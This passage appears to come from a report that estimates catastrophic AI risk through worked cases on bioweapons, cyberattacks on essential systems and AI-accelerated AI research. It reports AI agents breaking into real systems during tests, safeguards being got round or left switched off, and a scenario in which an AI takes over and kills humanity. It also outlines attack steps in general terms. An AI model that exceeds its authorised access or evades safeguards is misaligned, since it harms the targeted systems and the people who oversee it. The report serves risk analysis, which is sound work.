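Steinhardt argues that new technology alone is no reason to expect a rate far above the historical one, since people have invented many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. Past catastrophes mostly came from very large natural events, from organisms that copied themselves and spread, and from coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI resembles the last two because it can copy itself and AI systems could coordinate. This is a good reason to estimate a rate above the historical one, but it doesn't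 show how far above.

### Does slow adoption keep capability from becoming harm?

The best-known argument for expecting a large gap between capability and harm is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. They compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to benefit from fully because owners had to redesign buildings and production. In dangerous settings, regulation and the need for reliability slow adoption further.

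For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor trust defences outside the model more than training it to refuse. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. Defenders can also use the same AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In the fuller formula, Narayanan and Kapoor expect d to rise with capability.

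Slow adoption is good protection when harm requires institutions to hand over control, as in a scenario where AI runs power stations. It is much weaker protection against an attacker, who doesn't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory. It can even help the attacker, because a power company that takes a year to install a fix stays exposed for that year, however quickly AI found the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against catastrophic misuse therefore depends more on fast defence than on slow adoption, so they want governments to invest in resilience.

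Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions. Later that year, members of both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it became far more general and capable than existing systems, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when such a system will arrive.

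Events in 2026 support parts of both views. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slow adoption offered no protection, because the break-in didn't require any customer to adopt anything. But after retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the incident shows how much such safeguards matter, and how dangerous it is to test a capable model without them.

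OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These delays fit the view that safety concerns slow deployment, but they were one company's decision after something had gone wrong, and a competitor might not do the same.

Disagreement about the risk of misuse is partly about timing. Openly downloadable models catch up with the best proprietary ones in an estimated four to eight months. If defenders can find and fix the important flaws in that time, a dangerous capability may do little harm once anyone can use it without safeguards. But most of the risk remains if repairs take years, as they can in equipment that power companies rarely replace.

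## Worked case: biological weapons

Suppose a small group makes a disease agent and uses it to start an epidemic. In general terms, the attack has five steps:

1. *Intent*: someone wants to cause mass casualties.
2. *Knowledge*: they work out what to make and how.
3. *Materials*: they get what they need.
4. *Laboratory work*: they produce the agent.
5. *Release*: they spread it among people.

Biosecurity experts long held that know-how, which the second and fourth steps both require, was the bottleneck. Some of it, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that such skills have been so hard to acquire that few people have them, which lowers the chance that one of those people wants to kill. If AI could teach these skills to anyone,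 more people could make an attempt and more attempts would succeed.

Tests of AI models provide no evidence about intent, but companies sometimes see hints of it in what users request. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a user who asked for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request. Scientists also do this kind of research to prepare for natural outbreaks, so the request doesn't show that anyone wanted a weapon.

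### Test scores

The best models score well above specialists on the AI Security Institute's general biology questions. The institute's troubleshooting questions, about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, are closer to laboratory work. Experts scored 44% on the biology ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did, with the best scoring about 83%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that include photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish.

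In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. They worked with 57 virologists to write its 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. Several models outperformed most of the virologists, even in the virologists' own specialities.

Companies now include the test in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives the experts' average as 22% and the model's score as 58%. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. With an older version of the testing software, Opus 5 scored higher, at 59% to Mythos 5's 56%, so differences of a few points between recent models mean little.

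Some developers report only part of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions but leaves out the 172 that need images. Its result covers only the other 107, so it doesn't belong in the same record as Anthropic's. The report also warns that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

Claude Mythos 5.1 also scored 81% and 87% on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 80% notable. All of these results concern answers and plans rather than laboratory work.

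### Two studies of people using AI

The AI Security Institute's virus-recovery study tested whether AI helps people plan. AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus, using a virus common in gene therapy. The models' biology filters were off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

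Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI. The AI group also got further through the procedures on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or slightly reduced success.

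The studies are compatible because AI can greatly improve written plans without getting many more people through the laboratory work. If poor plans had been the main obstacle in the laboratory, the odds of completion should have risen about as much as the odds of a feasible protocol, taking the completion rate from 6.6% to about 25%. The confidence interval for the trial's main result reaches only about 17%. Most participants probably failed for other reasons, and those with only the internet could also look up standard techniques. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

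Beginners may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, errors that a trained biologist would be more likely to notice. A high score on questions that experts wrote in technical language may therefore be better evidence of a model's usefulness to experts than to beginners.

It is less clear whether practice with AI would help. In the AI Security Institute's internal studies, novices who used a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. Keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder, which could explain the institute's finding.

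### What the trial can't rule out

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A moderate effect could still matter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert estimates to convert test results into a yearly risk of an epidemic. It considers a case in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The trial, which used easier tasks, gives a best estimate of a 1.4-point fall, but its confidence interval extends to a rise of almost 11 points. The result is evidence against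 the ten-point assumption but does not rule it out.

The larger problem is that the trial ended in August 2025, and participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for most of it. Models have improved since then, some specialised biology tools now make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and people have had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still the best public evidence on how test scores translate into laboratory success, because models were already beating experts on written questions at the time.

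### Forecasts of epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models had already reached that level when the study came out.

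If these yearly risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. With protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, their median estimate of the yearly risk fell to 0.4%.

The experts who gave the 1.5% figure were imagining a world in which AI had passed the test, and they may have assumed that it would be better at many other things too. We therefore can't conclude that the risk rose to 1.5% when models passed. A later survey suggests that the score alone was not so alarming. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) about the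 risk of a similar epidemic in 2028. Models had already reached the test result when they were asked, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panels were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

| Survey | What the respondents assumed or knew | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 experts | No particular AI result | 0.3% |
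| 2025 experts | AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| 2025 experts | The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before seeing the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | After seeing them | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The second panel had also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual rates. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but their errors are a reason to be cautious about the 1.5% figure, which came from people with similar expertise. Specialists may underestimate how hard their own work is for a beginner. Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about written tests, where AI has improved faster than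 most of them expected.

Respondents thought much of the risk depended on steps other than laboratory work. In the last row of the table, a fivefold improvement in laboratory success only slightly more than doubled their estimate of the risk. This may be partly because their definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which novices with AI would do little to increase.

Respondents still disagreed widely. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

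### The threshold decisions of 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November the company also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic applies the CB-1 protections to Opus 5.5 as a precaution, because it thinks it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed that level. This doesn't show that a novice with Opus 5.5 could make a weapon, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that novices with earlier models could.

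The case against CB-2 rests mainly on human judgement. Biology experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, which would mean its advice was like that of a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with new ideas. It also presented guesses as figures and made errors that only knowledgeable users tended to catch.

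In a safer exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of the two plant disease specialists from those of the three general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who answered said they could not have completed the task without the AI model. This result is less comforting because it suggests that AI can already replace some specialist knowledge for trained biologists.

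Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its finding that 13 of 16 participants in one biology exercise could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed its decision.

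*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, also agrees with the conclusion but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of the three compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a zero. The reviewers estimate that in one automated test, human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the comparison may understate what the model can do. Anthropic published no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks, although it let outsiders examine the model for other dangers.

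Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. Before May 2026, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. The new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this is harder to meet and assumes that a shortage of such specialists is the only bottleneck. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones and wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

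Anthropic restricted access anyway. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies now make many such decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes intermediate levels tied to how far AI has reduced each bottleneck, which would make the decisions easier to check.

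Safeguards have improved, but they are not secure. The AI Security Institute has found a way around the protections of every system it has tested. For biological requests, its experts took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. Companies can also fail to turn their protections on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months. The danger was limited because the chats were with contractors rather than the public, but a risk estimate that assumes the filters always work would be too low.

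### Getting the materials

None of the studies tested whether AI helps someone get the materials and set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies to choose from. They also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry a project from beginning to end.

The closest test in Anthropic's system card measures whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten disease agents. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that passing means the designs would work in reality. No one places an order in this test, so it doesn't show whether a supplier would ask who the customer is or refuse to deliver.

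If AI removes the shortage of know-how, getting the materials could become the bottleneck. How hard they are to get would depend largely on how well suppliers check orders and customers, which no record of AI capability measures.

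## Worked case: cyberattacks on essential systems

A hacker needs no laboratory and no supplies, so the physical bottleneck that may hold back a biological attack is missing here. In general terms, an attack on a power grid, water supply, payment system or hospital has five steps:

1. *Finding a flaw*: the attacker discovers a weakness in software that the target uses.
2. *Exploiting it*: they turn the weakness into a working attack.
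3. *Reaching the systems that matter*: they get into the network and through it to the machines that run the service.
4. *Disruption*: they stop the power, water, payments or treatment.
5. *Lasting damage*: the service stays down although people are trying to restore it.

Tests of AI models cover the first three steps much better than the last two.

### Costly attacks and catastrophic ones

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. The attackers had succeeded at the first four steps and failed at the fifth. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. That is ten times the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk,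 but most people outside the affected companies barely noticed.

*Electric grid cyberattack*, a threat model published on the forum LessWrong, sets its threshold at $100 billion in damage, ten times that of the NotPetya cyberattack. It finds that even governments struggle to carry out much smaller attacks on power grids, and infers that an AI system would need highly sophisticated hacking abilities to make a $100 billion attack possible. It also argues that a yearly probability of only 1% to 5% would justify special attention. Over ten years, those rates give a 10% to 40% chance of at least one such attack.

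### Hacking ability has outrun the trend line

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best-documented trend, based on 80% time horizons for hacking tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months, or grew a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster estimate doesn't depend on a single model. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

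Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The jump was large, though this comparison exaggerates it because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it was released.

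AISI can't tell whether the two models began a faster trend or were a one-off. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so its tests can't distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with a week-long horizon. Without AISI's cap on how much text a model may process, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

### Practice networks

AISI gets around this problem with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without human help.

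| Practice network | What it simulates | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview: 0 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured research company with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the attack in six of ten attempts, but with so few attempts the difference could be luck.

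Progress on Cooling Tower matters more for power and water because Cooling Tower is the only one of the three networks that includes industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The first version of Mythos Preview never reached the industrial part because it got stuck in the office computers. The newer version completed the whole attack three times. So within weeks, and without a new product announcement, a model became able to do something close to the bottleneck step of the blackout example.

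AISI built Zero Energy over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Despite its name, the test has nothing to do with electricity. AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of doing so.

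It was also cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra. A thousand attempts at the lower price would cost $168,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Lower prices let attackers make more attempts, which raises the risk even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. This is why SaferAI's cyber risk models include the number of attacks as a separate factor.

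### What the practice networks lack

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but none of the three networks had staff to investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra during a typical run. AISI's results therefore provide no evidence on whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network.

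Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this makes an attack harder because there are fewer ways in, but also easier because there is less to search. Because of the setup error, the models had no passwords but effectively began as if someone had already broken in for them. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, which would show how much of the models' success depended on where they started.

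The largest gap is at the fifth step. A practice network has no engineers who can run a pumping station by hand, no spare transformers and no hospital that can switch to paper records. A model that succeeds on every practice network might still cause only a short outage in a real attack, and the record would not show this limit.

Some of these gaps could also lead us to underestimate the danger. Many hospitals and water companies have weaker security than Zero Energy, and they can't always take old equipment offline to repair it. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems by accident during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods.

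### When a capability is beyond recall

A developer can withdraw a closed model because it runs only on computers the developer controls. Once an *open-weight* model is released, anyone can download its parameters and run it, and no one can recall the copies. Defenders therefore have until an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed one to fix the systems the closed one could attack.

That deadline has been coming sooner. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on separate hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the practice networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag is longer for long attacks than for single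 tasks, though AISI considers the evidence on long attacks weaker because it has so few practice networks.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. Open-weight models would then have time horizons roughly a third to a half as long as those of the best closed models. They would also improve just as fast, so a steady lag would give defenders more time but wouldn't protect them permanently.

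The lag has since held, even though Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved so quickly that open-weight developers might have fallen further behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new, better-secured networks. Moonshot released its model in October and published the weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

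Moonshot had tried to limit the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The model still didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it or trick it into helping. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

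Other measurements give somewhat different lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. A joint British and American test of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 found a wide gap in exploiting flaws, and the model couldn't do the hardest levels (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). An analyst should therefore use the lag for the scenario's bottleneck step, if anyone has measured it.

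OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Adding 4 to 7 months puts an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects comparable ability in open models during 2027. Developers could miss these dates or decide not to publish the weights of such a model, but a power company that plans its repairs for 2028 is relying on one of these things happening.

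### Did Mythos Preview deserve the alarm?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but restricted it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Critics suspected that the restriction was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of the first two steps of an attack.

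Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks to measure how well models exploit known flaws, and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some critics saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

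The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The best counter-example is curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

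The distinction affects who benefits, because defenders can fix a flaw as soon as they know about it, but an attacker also needs a working exploit. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, the main change in April was in developing exploits, which only attackers strictly need. Exploits also help defenders by proving that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this saved them a lot of time. It concludes that if such a model were widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

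### Flaws and attacks in 2026

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that were exploited stayed constant, but 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. Attackers therefore had about twice as many flaws in use. They didn't necessarily do twice as much damage, because one flaw may lead to a single break-in and another to thousands. Attackers may also have switched from old flaws to new ones.

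Repairs can't always keep up with the discovery of flaws. In Anthropic's public list of flaws that its models found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). An attacker with a similar model could independently find any unrepaired flaw on such a list.

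Attackers nearly gained the advantage in October because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers published emergency repairs on 21 October, as The Next Web describes in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired.

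Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's unprotected decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. The emergency is good evidence that defenders can act within days when a flaw is famous and the repair is easy to install. It is weaker evidence about power and water systems, where installing a repair may mean shutting down equipment.

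### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some kinds of flaw can't be repaired. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made their discoveries separately. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

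The NCSC confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*). The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks rely on online (Bloomingbit, 2026, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*).

Many organisations share the same algorithms, so a broken algorithm could expose banks, hospitals and power companies at the same time, whereas a flaw in one company's software exposes that company's customers. Analysts who treat attacks on these sectors as independent would then badly underestimate the chance of losing several at once. Replacing an algorithm also takes much longer than installing a software patch, because every device that uses it has to change.

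None of AISI's practice networks tests for this ability, so someone following only the hacking record would have had no warning. AISI measured the lag of open-weight models mainly on breaking into systems, not on new mathematics, so that lag may not apply here. If it does, open-weight models could make similar discoveries within months of the public release of the models that made these. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which suggests they don't think there are many years to spare.

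### A step change without a catastrophe

On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre declared a step change in AI's offensive ability. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic standards. It warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably defeat any well-secured organisation, and it expects that defenders could detect such attacks. It wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, and considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

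Yet no AI-assisted attack has caused a catastrophe, and even ordinary attacks have not surged. In September and again in November, officials acknowledged seeing record numbers of repairs but no matching rise in attacks. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had predicted a transformation within months, not years. The evidence so far counts against that prediction, but half a year is too short to refute it.

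The absence of a catastrophic attack is much weaker evidence than the absence of a surge in ordinary attacks. If the yearly probability of a $100 billion attack had been 5% since April, there would still have been a 97% chance of seeing none by early December. Eight months is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 5% from one of 1%. Ordinary attacks happen every day, so a large change in their number would be noticeable much sooner.

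Attackers also had limited access to the new abilities during those months. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI kept safeguards on its public models, and no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 until November. The calm of 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about what happens while companies can still restrict access to their best models.

We have good reasons to expect this calm to end. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for every system they have to protect, while attackers can concentrate on a few. Dave Chismon of the NCSC adds that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. For example, an automated defence could wrongly shut down a hospital's computers and cause the same disruption as an attack.

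But the NCSC also considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Most criminals want money, and a company without electricity can't pay a ransom. Better tools would lead them to attack more companies rather than black out a country. The governments that might want a long blackout already have skilled hackers, so AI helps them less. They also have to consider retaliation.

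The two readings of the evidence lead to different expectations. Someone who thinks the step change will soon turn into harm should expect the following:

- Attacks rise sharply in the coming months. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, sees a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).
- The number of exploited flaws jumps again in 2027, once open models can solve networks like Zero Energy.
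- AI-powered attacks hit critical infrastructure by November 2028, as NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts.

If defences and limited motives will keep the harm small, the exploited share should fall below 1.4% as defenders find and repair more flaws, models should do much worse when AISI adds a security team to its practice networks, and outages should stay short even after open models catch up.

The NCSC's predictions could all come true without a catastrophe, since an AI-powered attack that shut one water plant for an afternoon would fulfil the last of them. On present evidence, a rise in costly attacks during 2027 is more likely than a $100 billion attack, because the tests cover the abilities needed for costly attacks and open models are close to having them. A $100 billion attack also requires many systems to fail at once and stay down for a long time. Longer outages would be the best early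 warning of such an attack, so analysts should record how many days hospitals and utilities take to recover as carefully as they record what the models can do.

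## Worked case: AI that speeds up AI research

Attackers in the biological and hacking cases have to wait for companies to build better models. In this scenario, AI shortens that wait by doing a growing share of AI research, so each model helps its developers build a better successor sooner. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

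The scenario has four steps:

1. AI makes a company's researchers much more productive.
2. The company's models improve faster as a result.
3. The speed-up compounds until models far exceed human ability.
4. Someone misuses such a model, or people lose control of it.

Faster research does no harm by itself. It is dangerous because it brings other scenarios closer and leaves less time to prepare for them.

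### What a doubled pace does to other trends

Suppose time horizons double every 4 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, they double every 2 months.

| | 4-month doubling | 2-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Growth in two years | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| A 5-hour horizon after one year | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Time to reach a level ten doublings away | 40 months | 20 months |

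AI's hacking ability would also grow faster if it kept up with the general pace of AI progress. Halving the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months would raise yearly growth from almost sixfold to about 34-fold, but power companies wouldn't install repairs any faster.

However, an analyst shouldn't simply halve METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, because that would count some of the speed-up from AI twice. Companies had already used AI to build the newest models in that estimate.

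### When a speed-up compounds

A single doubling of the pace is much less dramatic than a pace that keeps rising. Suppose a "year of progress" is what companies achieved in 12 months before AI helped them, and each year of progress multiplies the pace by g. If g is 2, the first year of progress takes 12 months, the next takes 6 and the one after that takes 3. For any g above 1, the total time for endless progress is finite:

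12 × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = 12g / (g − 1) months

This gives 24 months if g is 2 and 72 months if g is 1.2. Real progress can't be endless, so the formula must fail at some point, but it could hold long enough to produce systems far beyond human ability. If g is 1, the pace stays constant. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, g is below 1 and progress slows.

A company that measures a doubling in its research pace still doesn't know g. The doubling might be a lasting but one-time gain from automating routine programming, with nothing comparable left to automate.

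### The scenario in "AI 2027"

The best-known scenario built on this loop is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates programming and then becomes superintelligent, both during 2027. In the takeover ending, a system called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

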